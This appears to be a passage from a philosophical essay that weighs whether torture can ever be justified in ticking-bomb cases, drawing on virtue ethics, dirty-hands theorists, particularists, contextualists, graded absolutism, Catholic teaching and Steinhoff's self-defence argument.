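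Curzer later developed the idea in *Virtue Ethics for the Real World* (2023). According to a review in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, he thinks the reasoning part of a virtue adapts to an unusual case faster than the emotional part. A person can therefore understand that she must do something while still finding it repugnant.

His other reason for separating virtue from rightness is that each virtue gives only a partial view of a situation. In *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics*, Curzer gives the example of a burning house. A courageous person looks out for smoke and falling beams, a benevolent person looks for people who need rescuing, and someone with both virtues does both. Because each view is partial, virtues can recommend different acts, as when a manager must choose between a needy applicant and a more deserving one. Hiring the needy applicant would be benevolent, but Curzer supposes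 it would also be unjust and wrong. Miller (2023), in *From the Right Action to Human Flourishing*, gives a more serious example, in which telling a Nazi at the door that you are hiding a Jewish family in your basement would be honest but wrong.

Curzer describes torture as vicious and refusal as virtuous, which fits the explanation from habit better than the explanation from conflicting virtues. In the explanation from habit, a person has to do something that no virtue recommends. If the interrogator instead faced a conflict between virtues, torture would be benevolent towards the victims as well as cruel to the captive, and refusing would also be vicious in one respect.

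### What Curzer preserves and what he gives up

Curzer admits that vicious duties and virtuous wrongs sound odd, but he thinks we need them to keep several plausible beliefs about morality. One is that the ticking-bomb case is as horrible as it seems. Someone who was sure she had to torture would still recoil, and we would worry about her if she did not. Another is that people become virtuous through practice. A child who learns not to hurt people acquires a general reluctance, and practice could not teach her a reluctance that vanishes only when hurting someone is required.

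Curzer also wants to keep Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, or self-control. A virtuous person does the right thing without a struggle, while a continent person has to overcome a desire not to. If torture were the virtuous act in an emergency, an interrogator who tortured with ease would be better than one who had to force herself. That seems backwards, and Curzer avoids this conclusion by denying that the torture is virtuous. He can also say that moral duty overrides other considerations and that morality never both requires and forbids the same act.

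Explaining virtuous people's aversion to torture as a habit may make the viciousness of torture too superficial. A British driver in France may recoil from driving on the right because he has always kept to the left, but doing so in France isn't bad. Meisels objects that Curzer makes torture merely "out of character" for virtuous people, when getting dirty hands should mean acquiring a severe moral blemish. Curzer could reply that good people dislike torture because of what it does to the victim, which is just as bad in an emergency. But then the victim's suffering is a strong reason not to torture, and he has to explain why the reasons for torture are stronger.

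Curzer also has to give up Hursthouse's definition of right action as what a virtuous person would characteristically do. The definition fails if a virtuous person would characteristically refuse to torture in a case where refusing is wrong. Hole (2024), in *Virtue Ethics for the Real World*, a review of Curzer's book, describes abandoning the definition as a fundamental change that requires revisions to the rest of the theory. The definition was attractive because it explained rightness through virtue, so Curzer needs another explanation of rightness.

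Curzer, as quoted by Miller, grounds right action in "the practical wisdom of virtuous people, rather than the endorsement of their virtues". This keeps his theory within virtue ethics, but he then has to explain how practically wise people choose when the virtues conflict. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review finds him vague on this point. Curzer says that one virtue gives a more sensible view of the situation than another, and that people can tell which by comparing each view with paradigm cases. In the ticking-bomb case, the result depends on the paradigm chosen. The interrogator should torture if she resembles someone defending a child from a murderer, but not if she resembles a secret policeman with a prisoner in a cell.

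Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, define right action differently. They too are concerned with objections in which the right act is not the virtuous one. Curzer's example is a recovering alcoholic who skips her best friend's wedding because there will be an open bar. A temperate person would go and drink moderately, but the alcoholic is right to stay away. Nieswandt and Hlobil say that an act is right if it could result from a good practical inference, the kind of reasoning people must be disposed to use for their society to flourish. Whether torture can be right would then depend on whether a flourishing society needs people who are disposed to conclude that they should torture. Such people might stop a bomber, but they might also torture many others by mistake.

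### Walzer and de Wijze on dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer thinks morality is less tidy than Curzer believes. In *Political Action* (1973), he imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate, his officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader. The rebel "knows or probably knows" the location of hidden bombs that will explode in apartment buildings within 24 hours. The politician gives the order, although he believes that torture is "wrong, indeed abominable, not just sometimes, but always".

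Walzer thinks that the politician was right to order torture and that he also did wrong by ordering it. Philosophers call this having dirty hands. *Dirty Virtue*, an essay on Walzer, finds in his argument an odd kind of virtue ethics, in which a good politician must be guilty and feel guilty. Feeling guilty shows that he still takes the rule against torture seriously, and a politician who felt no guilt would probably order torture more readily the next time.

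According to Meisels, Kai Nielsen replies that there is no paradox here, because the politician chose the lesser of two evils and so did nothing wrong, however unpleasant the choice was. Thomas Nagel thinks instead that the politician would do wrong whatever he chose, and that the dilemma has no solution. Meisels herself thinks that an emergency may excuse a person for torturing but does not justify the torture.

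One way to choose between Walzer and Nielsen is to ask what the politician would owe the victim afterwards. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient's life may regret it, but has nothing to apologize for. If the police tortured a bomber's small daughter to make him talk, they would owe her at least an apology, even if they saved a city. This supports Walzer's claim that a justified act can still wrong someone. It is less clear that the bomber himself could demand an apology if he were the one tortured.

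In *The Torture Debate in America* (2006), a review of a book with the same title, Stephen de Wijze argues that people get dirty hands whichever way they decide about torture. In his view, the arguments for and against torture in a ticking-bomb case are both largely persuasive, and people who accept only one side are guilty of either moral callousness or moral vanity. The duty not to torture still counts when a stronger duty overrides it, so the torturer is left with a moral stain. De Wijze thinks a leader who refuses to torture is stained too, because he has failed to protect people who depended on him.

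If he is right, nobody can keep their hands clean by refusing to torture. Since either choice would leave a moral stain, de Wijze decides between them by looking at what is at stake. He thinks that letting tens of thousands of people die would take "a rather fanatical devotion to moral principles", and that torture is sometimes a duty. He still opposes legalizing it, even with warrants from judges. He thinks an interrogator who tortures should face criminal charges and try to convince a court that there was no alternative.

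De Wijze insists that ticking-bomb cases really happen. His main example is from 2003, when police in Haifa, Israel, arrested an 18-year-old who then led them to a belt of explosives he had planned to use in a suicide attack. But as de Wijze admits, the newspaper report does not mention how the police questioned him. The case shows that a captive may have urgent information, but not that torture is the only way to get it.

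A person can also believe in dirty hands without believing that anyone should torture. Hall (2022) argues in *Torture and Ticking Bombs* that torture in Walzer's example only stands in for any immoral act that works. The example may show that leaders should sometimes do terrible things in an emergency, but whether they should torture depends on its effectiveness, and Hall thinks the evidence suggests it doesn't work. William Casebeer similarly concludes in *Torture Interrogation of Terrorists* that torture is permissible in tightly constrained circumstances, but that any particular decision to use it will be practically impossible to justify.

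### Can a virtue demand cruelty?

Reid charges that people who think virtue can demand cruelty have changed their idea of virtue. This charge applies to anyone who calls the torture itself a virtuous act, as a follower of Slote might if the interrogator's motives were pure. It does not apply to Curzer, Walzer or de Wijze, who all think torture is vicious or wrong.

In Curzer's view, duty requires the cruel act, even though the act is still contrary to kindness. To answer him, an absolutist would have to show that a vicious act could never be practically wise. Aristotle's view that only good people can be practically wise would help. But even good people might have to choose between two acts that are both vicious in some way, and Curzer rejects the related view that a person who has one virtue must have them all.

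An absolutist might say instead that a person who is willing to torture does not have the virtues of kindness and justice. But people seem able to have other virtues and still make exceptions. A woman who lies to the Nazi at her door is still an honest person, and Curzer thinks that people can be virtuous even if they very occasionally act wrongly. The absolutist therefore has to explain why one act of torture is different from one lie. The best explanation is that a lie can leave the person who hears it unharmed, while torture directly attacks someone whom kindness and justice are supposed to protect. This suggests that torture needs a far stronger justification than lying does, but it does not show that torture can never be justified.

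## Contextualism: when circumstances change what counts

Curzer, Walzer and de Wijze think that an interrogator may have to torture in an emergency, but that doing so is still vicious or wrong. Some contextualists go further and think that circumstances can change what a fact counts for, so that something bad about an act in one case may not be bad in another.

Four different views are called contextualist or resemble contextualism. Joseph Fletcher thought that we should decide each case individually, guided by love. Jonathan Dancy thinks that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Semantic contextualists think that words such as "ought" and "wrong" express different things in different conversations. Pragmatists hold that every moral belief is open to revision, including the belief that torture is always wrong.

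People often confuse these views with relativism, on which moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a society, and no standards are uniquely correct. A relativist might say that torture was right by the standards of the Greek junta and wrong by those of its opponents, and that there is no further question of who was right. Fletcher and Dancy would disagree, since they think a whole society can be wrong about a moral question. Semantic contextualism and pragmatism come closer to relativism, though neither has to be relativist.

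### Fletcher's law of love

Fletcher, who taught social ethics at an Episcopalian seminary in Massachusetts, wanted a middle way between legalism, which applies moral rules whatever the circumstances, and the view that there are no moral laws. In *Situation Ethics* (1966), he accepts only one law, to do the most loving thing. By love he means *agape*, the goodwill that Christians owe even to people they do not like. Christianity Today's *Watergate Ethics* quotes him as saying that all other rules and principles are "only contingent" and hold only when they serve love. Patheos' *Second (or Third) Thoughts about Situation Ethics (Part 2)* quotes him as writing that "only the end justifies the means: nothing else".

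So Fletcher could not rule out torture in advance. He would have to ask whether torturing this captive served love better than refusing, and the captive is one of the people he is supposed to love. The answer depends on what love requires, which Fletcher leaves unclear. The theologian James Gustafson remarked that the word "love" runs through Fletcher's book "like a greased pig". According to Christianity Today, Fletcher gives contradictory definitions but most often describes the loving act as the one that produces the greatest good for the greatest number. On that definition, he would judge the ticking-bomb case as a utilitarian does, and in Allhoff's version he would have to recommend torture.

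Fletcher was not a relativist, because his one law applies to everybody, and a torturer who sincerely thinks he is being loving may be mistaken. He was not a very thorough contextualist either, because he thought at least one thing counts the same way in every situation, as his chapter title "Love Only Is Always Good" indicates.

### Reasons that change direction

Particularists start by observing that moral rules keep turning out to have exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, but self-defence does not excuse people who use far more force than they need. Particularists suspect that the list of exceptions, and of exceptions to the exceptions, never ends.

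Ross could have accepted this, but he thought that a promise always gives you some reason to keep it, even when a weightier duty overrides that reason. Dancy denies this and defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against an act, in another.

Pleasure is a common example of something that can count for or against an act, depending on what the person takes pleasure in. If two friends are wondering whether to play tennis, the fact that they would enjoy it is a reason to play. But if a prison guard enjoys beating a prisoner, most people think that his enjoyment makes the beating worse. If pleasure always counted in favour of an act, his enjoyment would make the beating slightly less bad than one that bored him.

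Holists also distinguish a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. Suppose you promise to lend your neighbour a van. The promise is a reason to lend it to him. Having promised freely enables the promise to count, but is not a second reason to lend the van. If he had threatened you, the threat would have disabled the promise, and you would have no reason to keep it and owe him no apology for breaking it. Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. If you need the van to take a child to hospital, the child's need outweighs your promise, but the promise still counts and you should probably apologize.

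This distinction affects what an interrogator would owe a captive she tortured. If the danger from the bomb outweighed his suffering, she may still have something to regret or make up for, as Walzer and de Wijze believe. If his guilt disabled his suffering as a reason against torture, she would have done nothing that called for regret.

Some critics reply that holists describe reasons incompletely. On their view, the full reason to lend the van is that you freely promised to do something permissible, and that always counts in favour. Garrett Cullity answers them in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by him and Richard Holton. He argues that a reason must be something that could move a sensible person to act. A sensible person goes to the pub because she would enjoy it, not because she would enjoy it in a way that involves no sadism. The absence of sadism matters, but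 it is normally a background condition rather than part of her reason.

Roger Crisp offers another reply, which is closer to the virtue ethicist's case against torture. He thinks that words for virtues and vices name the reasons that never change. Some lies, such as bluffs at cards, are not dishonest, but dishonesty always counts against an act. If cruelty works the same way, a virtue ethicist can accept that many simpler features count for an act in some cases and against it in others, and still insist that cruelty always counts against it. Particularists disagree among themselves about this. As Väyrynen explains, some think that an act can occasionally be better for being cruel, while others accept that cruelty always counts against an act and apply holism only to features described in non-moral terms.

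### Could a captive's agony count for nothing?

Torture for information normally has at least two bad features, since the interrogator forces someone to act against his will and makes him suffer. It is fairly easy to imagine the first losing its moral force. Cullity thinks we normally have a reason not to force people to do things, but that this reason may disappear when what they want is evil. Similarly, he thinks there is no reason at all not to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. The bomber wants to keep silent so that his bomb will kill people, so a contextualist can say that there is nothing wrong with making him talk as such, or with tricking him into it.

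His suffering is harder to dismiss, even for someone who thinks that a murderer deserves to suffer or has forfeited any claim to be spared. Suppose the interrogator has two methods that would work equally well and equally fast, but one hurts much more. If the captive's pain counted for nothing, she could use either. Nearly everyone would say that she must use the less painful one and stop as soon as he has told her everything. The simplest explanation is that his pain counts against the torture throughout, even if he is guilty.

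A believer in harsh retribution could resist this by saying that the bomber deserves all of the pain, so more of it would be no worse. But even people who think criminals deserve to suffer usually think they deserve a certain amount, after a trial, as punishment. The interrogator is not punishing him, and she will stop when he talks, whether or not he has suffered as much as he deserves.

A particularist does not have to deny any of this. Holists claim that a feature can be a reason without counting the same way everywhere. They can still allow that a few features do count the same way everywhere because of what they are, and Dancy accepts that causing pointless pain to unwilling innocent people might be one. Many particularists also believe in "default reasons". In Väyrynen's example, the colour of someone's shoelaces has no moral importance unless something gives it some, as when red laces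 are a signal to an accomplice in a crime. Pain, by contrast, is bad unless something prevents it from being bad, and anyone who thinks a particular pain is not bad has to explain why. Nothing about the ticking-bomb case seems to prevent the captive's agony from being bad, since the lives at stake are a reason to hurt him but do not change the badness of his pain.

### Why "always counts against" is not "always wrong"

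Cullity defends what he calls weak particularism about reasons, on which some features can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Enjoyment can count either way, but he thinks that making other people suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. He also thinks it is always wrong, even if the victim is an evil megalomaniac whom somebody must harm to save the world. Perhaps you should make the megalomaniac suffer because that will save the world, but you should not do it for your own enjoyment.

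This amounts to an absolute prohibition on sadistic torture, and a contextualist can accept it. But the prohibition depends on the torturer's motive as well as his act, so it does not apply to a reluctant interrogator who only wants to find the bomb. Cullity's megalomaniac example even suggests that it may be right, and even required, to harm someone to prevent a catastrophe.

In the interrogator's case, the argument has shown at most that the captive's suffering always counts against torturing him. This is much weaker than the claim that torture is always wrong. A reason that always counts against an act can still be outweighed. The price of a house always counts against buying it, but people often buy houses without making a mistake because they have stronger reasons to buy. The strength of a reason can also vary, since an hour of agony counts for more than a minute.

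The same limitation applies to premise 2a of the argument for an absolute ban, which states that it is vicious to make a helpless person suffer against his will and not for his own good. A particularist can accept that such an act is always vicious in one respect but still, like Curzer, reject premise 4, which states that nobody should ever act viciously.

### Two conversations about one act

Dancy and Cullity ask what makes acts right or wrong, while semantic contextualists ask what people mean when they call acts right or wrong. Alex Silk explains the idea with the sentence "She won a medal", which may be about Anna in one conversation and somebody else in another. In *Contextualism in Ethics* (2019), Gunnar Björnsson gives the example that tourists who call the weather good mean that it suits a day at the beach, while farmers mean that it suits the crops. If both groups call the same weather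 good on a hot day in a drought, the tourists may be right and the farmers wrong.

Suppose the police torture a bomber, he tells them where the bomb is, and they defuse it. Maria discusses the case with members of a human rights group, who judge officials by a standard that forbids torture for any purpose. When she says "torturing him was wrong", she means that it violated this standard, which is true. Peter discusses the case with security advisers, who judge emergency measures by how many lives they save. If he said "torturing him was wrong", he would mean that some other measure would have saved more lives. Suppose this is false. Maria and Peter know the same facts about the torture, but the sentence is true in her conversation and false in his because it expresses a different claim in each.

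Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, gets a similar result without two standards. He thinks the basic moral facts are comparisons, such as that one act would have better results than another, and that the conversation determines which alternative people have in mind. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), he imagines somebody who rescues nine people from a burning building when she could have rescued all ten. Her act was good compared with rescuing nobody, but not compared with rescuing everybody. In the same way, torturing the bomber may be right compared with letting the bomb explode and wrong compared with tricking him into talking. In *Contextualism for consequentialists* (2005), Norcross concludes that rightness can no more be a property of acts than "hereness" can of places. If he is correct, an absolute ban on torture could not be a basic moral truth, although people might still have good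 reasons to adopt one.

An interrogator can accept that torture would be wrong in Maria's sense and not in Peter's, and still have to decide whether to torture the man in front of her. Björnsson suggests that when people ask themselves what they ought to do, they already have a set of considerations in mind, normally one they are willing to act on. That may be true of most decisions, but an interrogator torn between protecting the captive and saving the victims is trying to work out which considerations to act on.

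Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, admit that the truth of an "ought" sentence is not what matters most to people who have to act. They discuss a case in which floodwater threatens ten miners, who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would drown all ten, and blocking neither would save nine. He thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one would save five on average, and he concludes that he ought to block neither. Then a physicist who knows that the miners are in shaft A arrives and tells him that he ought to block it. According to Björnsson and Finlay, his conclusion may have been true given the information he had, while hers is true given the information she has. But it would be perverse for him to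 keep defending his earlier statement, because he wants to save the miners.

The rescuer and the physicist have the same goal, so better information leads them to agree, but Maria and Peter already agree about the facts. Björnsson and Finlay illustrate conflicts like theirs with Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to report Jim, a man escaping from slavery. His belief may be true relative to the standard he has learned, but we reject it relative to ours. Björnsson and Finlay think we still disagree with Huck about what to do, and that this matters more than whether a sentence is true. Similarly, Maria and Peter would give an interrogator opposite advice even if what each of them says is true.

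Whether this is relativism depends on how much the standards differ. Björnsson notes that some philosophers think moral words depend on context but all moral judgements refer to the same fundamental requirements. They would say that either Maria or Peter has misunderstood those requirements. Björnsson and Finlay think that some moral disputes involve different standards, so their view is relativist in that sense. Experiments that Björnsson cites give each side some support. People become less willing to call a moral judgement incorrect as the outlook behind it becomes more alien to them, but they still say that the person who made it disagrees with someone who denies it.

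### A ban that could in theory change

Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that began in the United States with Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Pragmatists think that any belief might need revision, that nobody can doubt all their beliefs at once, and that philosophers should pay attention to how ideas affect what people do. In *A Pragmatist Defence of the Ban on Torture*, Thaler (2016) argues that pragmatists can support a strong ban on torture, even though these views may seem to require them to treat it as negotiable. Thaler argues that they cannot support an absolute ban, only a contingent one that depends on the practices of a particular kind of society.

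Thaler begins with Richard Bernstein, a pragmatist who thinks that appeals to absolutes damage politics because they end discussion. Following Richard Rorty, Thaler replies that "absolute" can mean either "infallible" or "without exception". A former gambler may admit that his rule against betting could be too strict and still never place a bet. A pragmatist can likewise admit that she might be wrong about torture without agreeing to any exceptions.

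Thaler then compares the ban on torture with the rules of chess. Some rules regulate an activity that would exist without them, as table manners regulate eating. Others are constitutive, which means that they help to make the activity what it is, and without its rules there would be no game of chess. Thaler thinks that the ban on torture is a constitutive rule of liberal democracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

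1. Liberal democracy is first of all a way of protecting people from fear of official cruelty, an idea that Thaler takes from the political theorist Judith Shklar.
2. Torture by officials is an extreme form of that cruelty.
3. So a state that accepts torture gives up something that makes it a liberal democracy.
4. People who defend torture in the ticking-bomb case usually say that they want to protect liberal democracy.
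5. So they are undermining what they want to protect.

The ban is contingent because it grew out of the history of certain societies, and their members could revise it. But Thaler thinks they would need reasons from within their shared practices, and he does not think the defenders of torture have offered good ones. The American political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, for example, wanted to exempt "torture lite", meaning harsh treatment, such as a slap in the face, that she thought fell short of torture. Thaler treats this as a proposal to change the rule and responds with a study by Metin Başoğlu and colleagues (2007), which found that such supposedly milder methods caused mental suffering about as severe as physical torture, with similar long-term effects.

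Thaler's argument explains well why a democracy should not adopt Dershowitz's proposal to let judges issue torture warrants. It is less convincing about a single act of torture. A player who secretly moves a piece while his opponent is out of the room has cheated, but chess survives. Thaler worries about players who keep breaking the rules until nobody takes the game seriously. Several democracies have tortured people and remained democracies, so the damage must be a matter of degree. A defender of torture could therefore say that one hidden exception would do less damage than a nuclear explosion.

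The argument also applies only to people who share the practices of liberal democracy. Thaler accepts this and replies that everyone in the recent debate claimed to be defending freedom and democracy. He adds that people in other cultures may find arguments against torture in their own traditions. He does not claim that torture is acceptable wherever people approve of it, but he offers little argument to a dictator's interrogator who has no interest in liberal democracy. A virtue ethicist can at least tell that interrogator that he is being cruel.

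### Virtue without a rulebook

Some leading defenders of virtue ethics distrust rules as much as Dancy does, so belief in rules does not neatly separate virtue ethicists from contextualists. *Neither Generalism nor Particularism*, a paper that criticizes Dancy, quotes McDowell's view that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles but by being a certain kind of person". Particularists often name McDowell as an inspiration.

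McDowell's argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. People who understand cruelty can recognize new examples of it, although nobody can state a rule that picks out all and only cruel acts in neutral terms. Cruel acts include beatings, jokes, silences and some kinds of kindness, and they have only their cruelty in common. So people can use a word correctly without applying a rule that they could state without that word, contrary to what we tend to assume. If McDowell is right, a kind person does not rely on a list of forbidden acts, and no list could replace her judgement.

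Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith object that nobody could learn a moral word like "right" unless the acts it applies to had something in common that a finite mind could grasp. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy answers that people can learn from typical examples. We learn the word "bird" from creatures that fly and have feathers, and we still recognize a penguin as a bird. If people learn the word "cruel" in this way, it is hard to think of a more typical example than deliberately causing agony to a person who is tied up. So even without a definition of cruelty, a particularist has good reason to call torture cruel.

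Nussbaum also thinks that rules cannot capture everything a good person notices. She emphasizes Aristotle's comparison between good judgement and the flexible ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. For her, moral rules are mainly summaries of past wise decisions, and a new case may have features that no earlier one had. But she does not reject general thinking. Cullity, referring to her essay *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory*, counts her as a weak particularist about principles, meaning that she denies that any finite set of conditions guarantees a moral verdict. A weak particularist can still believe that certain features always count against an act. As Reid's use of her work shows, Nussbaum also recommends sticking to rules when people are hurried or biased.

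People who believe in absolute rules also need judgement to apply them, which further narrows the contrast with contextualism. *Neither Generalism nor Particularism* illustrates this with Kant, who thought that suicide was always wrong but asked whether it was suicide when the Roman hero Curtius threw himself to his death to save his country. A further rule might settle the question, but somebody would have to judge whether that rule applied, and so on without end. Similarly, an interrogator who accepts an absolute ban on torture still has to decide whether keeping a prisoner awake for three days is torture.

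Gustafson made a similar point in his 1965 article *Context versus Principles: A Misplaced Debate in Christian Ethics*. He argued that each label grouped together thinkers who had little in common. Those who began with the situation brought principles and religious beliefs to it, and those who began with principles had to study the situation to apply them. He thought theologians could start from the facts, moral principles, their beliefs about God or the character of a Christian life, but would need the others wherever they started. Time's article *Situation Ethics* listed Gustafson as one of the movement's chief American exponents, which suggests that people were using the label loosely.

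Gustafson was right about how people reason, but one real disagreement remains. Once a believer in absolute rules concludes that an act would be torture, he has finished deliberating. McDowell's virtuous person may reach the same conclusion and refuse just as firmly, but she has not committed herself to refusing in every future case. Reid, a virtue ethicist, sides with the absolute rule here.

### Special pleading

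Many critics of situation ethics feared that people who judge case by case would make exceptions whenever it suited them. David Hubbard, the president of an evangelical seminary in California, told Time that without ground rules "we can talk ourselves into a lot of things". A few years later Christianity Today asked whether President Nixon's aides were practicing situation ethics when they broke the law to help him and then covered it up in the Watergate scandal. An interrogator looking for a bomb is hurried and probably biased, and so is in an even worse position to judge than a political aide.

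Contextualists can answer that rules do not prevent special pleading either. An official who accepts an absolute ban on torture can deny that he is torturing anyone, and Elshtain's category of "torture lite" would make this easy for him. Väyrynen reports another particularist reply, that people who rely on principles look only for the features their principles mention and miss others that matter. For example, an official with a list of banned techniques may never notice that a permitted one is destroying the prisoner's mind.

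Particularists can also say that judging each case separately does not make the judgments arbitrary. If the captive's pain matters less today than it did yesterday, something must have changed, and the interrogator has to explain why the change matters. Holton thinks she can also be asked for a principle. He suggests that no finite set of principles yields every true moral verdict, but that each true verdict may follow from some true principles together with the facts. He compares this with arithmetic, where Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary. On Holton's view, principles are of little use for finding the right answer, but people can use them to justify it to others.

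This is a good answer to the charge that particularism is arbitrary. It is less helpful to the people in the interrogation room, because the interrogator will usually have to justify herself after the torture. Väyrynen points out that a principle can be too simple to be strictly true and still be a better guide than a person's judgement. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" probably leaves out some exceptions, but someone who follows it will seldom go wrong.

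A particularist could treat "never torture" as a guide of this kind. Some would be reluctant, because they think following principles makes people morally lazy. But the only mistake this rule could cause is a refusal to torture when torture was right. Such cases are extremely rare, if they exist at all, and frightened officials fairly often believe they have found one. A particularist who accepts this can tell interrogators never to torture, even though she does not think torture is wrong in every possible case.

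## Ranking values: weights, thresholds and strict priority

Particularists leave the interrogator to judge each case herself. Philosophers and theologians who rank values try to give her more guidance by working out in advance which value or duty should prevail in a conflict. They disagree about how to rank not torturing against saving lives, and the answer depends partly on whether the ranking uses weights, thresholds or strict priority.

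### Three structures

The simplest method is to weigh everything on one scale, so that enough of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. With a threshold, a duty gives way only when enough is at stake. Under strict priority, no amount of a lower value can outweigh a higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, putting every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever the later letters are.

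Suppose torturing a captive has a chance *p* of saving *N* lives, and let *c* be the weight given to the torture, counted in lives. Torture then saves *p* × *N* lives on average, so someone who weighs values against each other will permit it when *p* × *N* is greater than *c*.

Suppose 100 people are in danger and the torture counts as heavily as five deaths. If torture has a 10 per cent chance of saving them, it saves ten lives on average, and weighing permits it. If the chance is only 1 per cent, it saves one life on average, and weighing forbids it. A threshold of 1,000 expected lives forbids torture in both cases. But if 100,000 people are in danger and the chance is 10 per cent, torture saves 10,000 lives on average, and the threshold permits it. Strict priority for not torturing forbids it however many people are in danger.

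| Chance of success (*p*) | Lives at stake (*N*) | Expected lives saved | Weighing (*c* = 5) | Threshold of 1,000 | Strict priority for not torturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | permits | forbids | forbids |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | permits | permits | forbids |

A threshold differs from a heavier weight, even though a person who set *c* at 1,000 would give the same answers about the bomb. The two methods disagree when torturing one person is the only way to stop a gang from torturing two others. Two tortures weigh twice as much as one, whatever weight each has, so weighing favours torturing the one. A believer in thresholds can agree that two tortures are worse than one and still refuse, because the harm is far below the threshold.

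### Higher and lower commands

The American evangelical philosopher Norman Geisler developed a religious version of strict priority called graded absolutism. He was responding to Fletcher, who had argued that anyone with several absolute rules will eventually find that two of them conflict. Geisler accepted that such conflicts happen but did not want to reduce morality to the single law of love. He argues in *Any Absolutes?* (1995) that moral duties come from God's unchanging nature, so they bind everyone everywhere.

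In *Biblical Absolutes and Moral Conflicts* (1974), Geisler argued that some of God's commands rank above others. When two conflict, a person must obey the higher one and is exempt from the lower. For example, someone who lies to a murderer to save a life has obeyed the higher command. *Does the Bible Give Absolute Rules or Only Conditional Ones*, from Apologetics Press, quotes Geisler's claim that God "does not hold a person guilty" for breaking the lower law in such a case. Geisler compared the lower law to gravity, which has no exceptions even though a magnet can lift a nail.

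William Luck, another evangelical, argues in *Moral Conflicts and Evangelical Ethics* (1987) that this comparison fails because forces come in degrees but obligations do not. If the lower command still binds, the person who breaks it has disobeyed God. If it does not bind, there was no real conflict. Luck also points out that only the highest command in such a ranking can be absolute, because every other command gives way to a higher one.

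Geisler also never gives a full ranking. According to Luck, he offers two slightly different lists of principles for constructing one, and those principles would need ranking too. An interrogator therefore cannot determine what to do from graded absolutism alone. She must torture if protecting innocent life ranks above not torturing, and must refuse if it ranks lower. In either case she is guiltless, even if she refuses and the bomb explodes.

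Luck's own solution is to deny that God's commands ever truly conflict. He examined apparent conflicts, especially in the Bible, and concluded that in each case a person could act without breaking any command. Someone who refuses to torture could reason the same way, since the bomber, not she, will kill the victims. But this reasoning works only if she has no duty to save them by every available means.

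### Pain as a premoral evil

Catholic theologians had a similar argument. From the 1960s some of them, known as proportionalists, held that people should judge an act by weighing all the good and bad it does in its circumstances. They distinguished moral evil from "premoral" evils such as pain, injury and death. A surgeon who amputates a leg causes a premoral evil but does nothing wrong, because saving the patient's life is a proportionate reason. Proportionalists thought the same reasoning could justify some acts the Church had always forbidden.

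A proportionalist interrogator would therefore ask whether saving the lives at stake is a proportionate reason for causing so much pain. She might decide that it never is, because torture also badly damages the torturer and the state. But she would reach this conclusion by weighing those harms against the lives, so new facts could change it.

In *Veritatis Splendor*, a letter to the Catholic bishops, John Paul II (1993) rejects this method. He argues that nobody can calculate all the good and bad consequences of an act, and that the criteria for measuring them "remain obscure". This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have a precise formula, but it is weaker against the proportionalists' basic idea, because people often compare very different goods without one. The theologian Edward Vacek remarked that if such comparisons were impossible, we could not say that a human being is worth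 more than a stone.

John Paul II relies more heavily on the idea that an act's morality depends first on its object, meaning what the person chooses to do. He borrows an example from Thomas Aquinas, in which a man robs someone to feed the poor. The man's purpose is good, but he has still chosen robbery. John Paul II thinks some objects are intrinsically evil, so good intentions and special circumstances can make the act less evil but never right. He quotes a list of shameful acts from the Second Vatican Council that includes "physical and mental torture".

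The list also includes deportation and "any kind of homicide", although Catholic teaching allows killing in self-defence. Its terms therefore need careful definition before they can identify acts that are always wrong. The definition of torture, unlike that of murder, does not mention justification, which counts against the claim a defender of torture might make that the list covers only unjustified torture.

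In the numerical example, his view gives the same answers as strict priority, but he does not claim that a captive's pain matters more than any number of lives. He thinks, much as Reid does, that the torturer's aim already makes the act wrong. He also has less need of a ranking than Geisler, because a person can obey every prohibition at once by doing none of the forbidden acts.

### The innocent before the guilty

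Steinhoff also starts from rights and duties, but he concludes that torture is sometimes permissible. Gregory Fried, in *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review of Steinhoff's 2013 book of that title, reports that Steinhoff calls himself a threshold deontologist. His main defence of torture, however, does not depend on any large number of lives. He sets it out in *Torture: The Case for Dirty Harry and against Alan Dershowitz* (2006), and it can be summarized like this:

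1. A person may kill a culpable aggressor if nothing else will save an innocent victim.
2. Killing someone is normally worse than torturing him for a limited time.
3. A captive who has hidden a bomb or a kidnapped child, and will not say where, is in the same moral position as an aggressor.
4. So a person may torture such a captive if nothing else will save an innocent victim.

In the film *Dirty Harry* (1971), a kidnapper has left a girl in a hole where she will suffocate. A police officer, Harry, catches him and presses a foot on his wounded leg to find out where she is. Steinhoff thinks Harry is right, because the kidnapper has created a situation where either he or the girl must suffer, so it is fair that he should.

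To support step 3, Steinhoff takes an example from Phillip Montague. A doctor who wants a patient dead swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. Only an immediate operation can recover it in time, and the operation will kill the doctor. The doctor is no longer attacking anybody, but Montague and Steinhoff think it is right to save the patient, because the doctor is to blame for the danger. The example is a good reply to the claim that a captive cannot be a threat. It less clearly supports torture, because the surgeon needs the pacemaker and not the doctor's pain.

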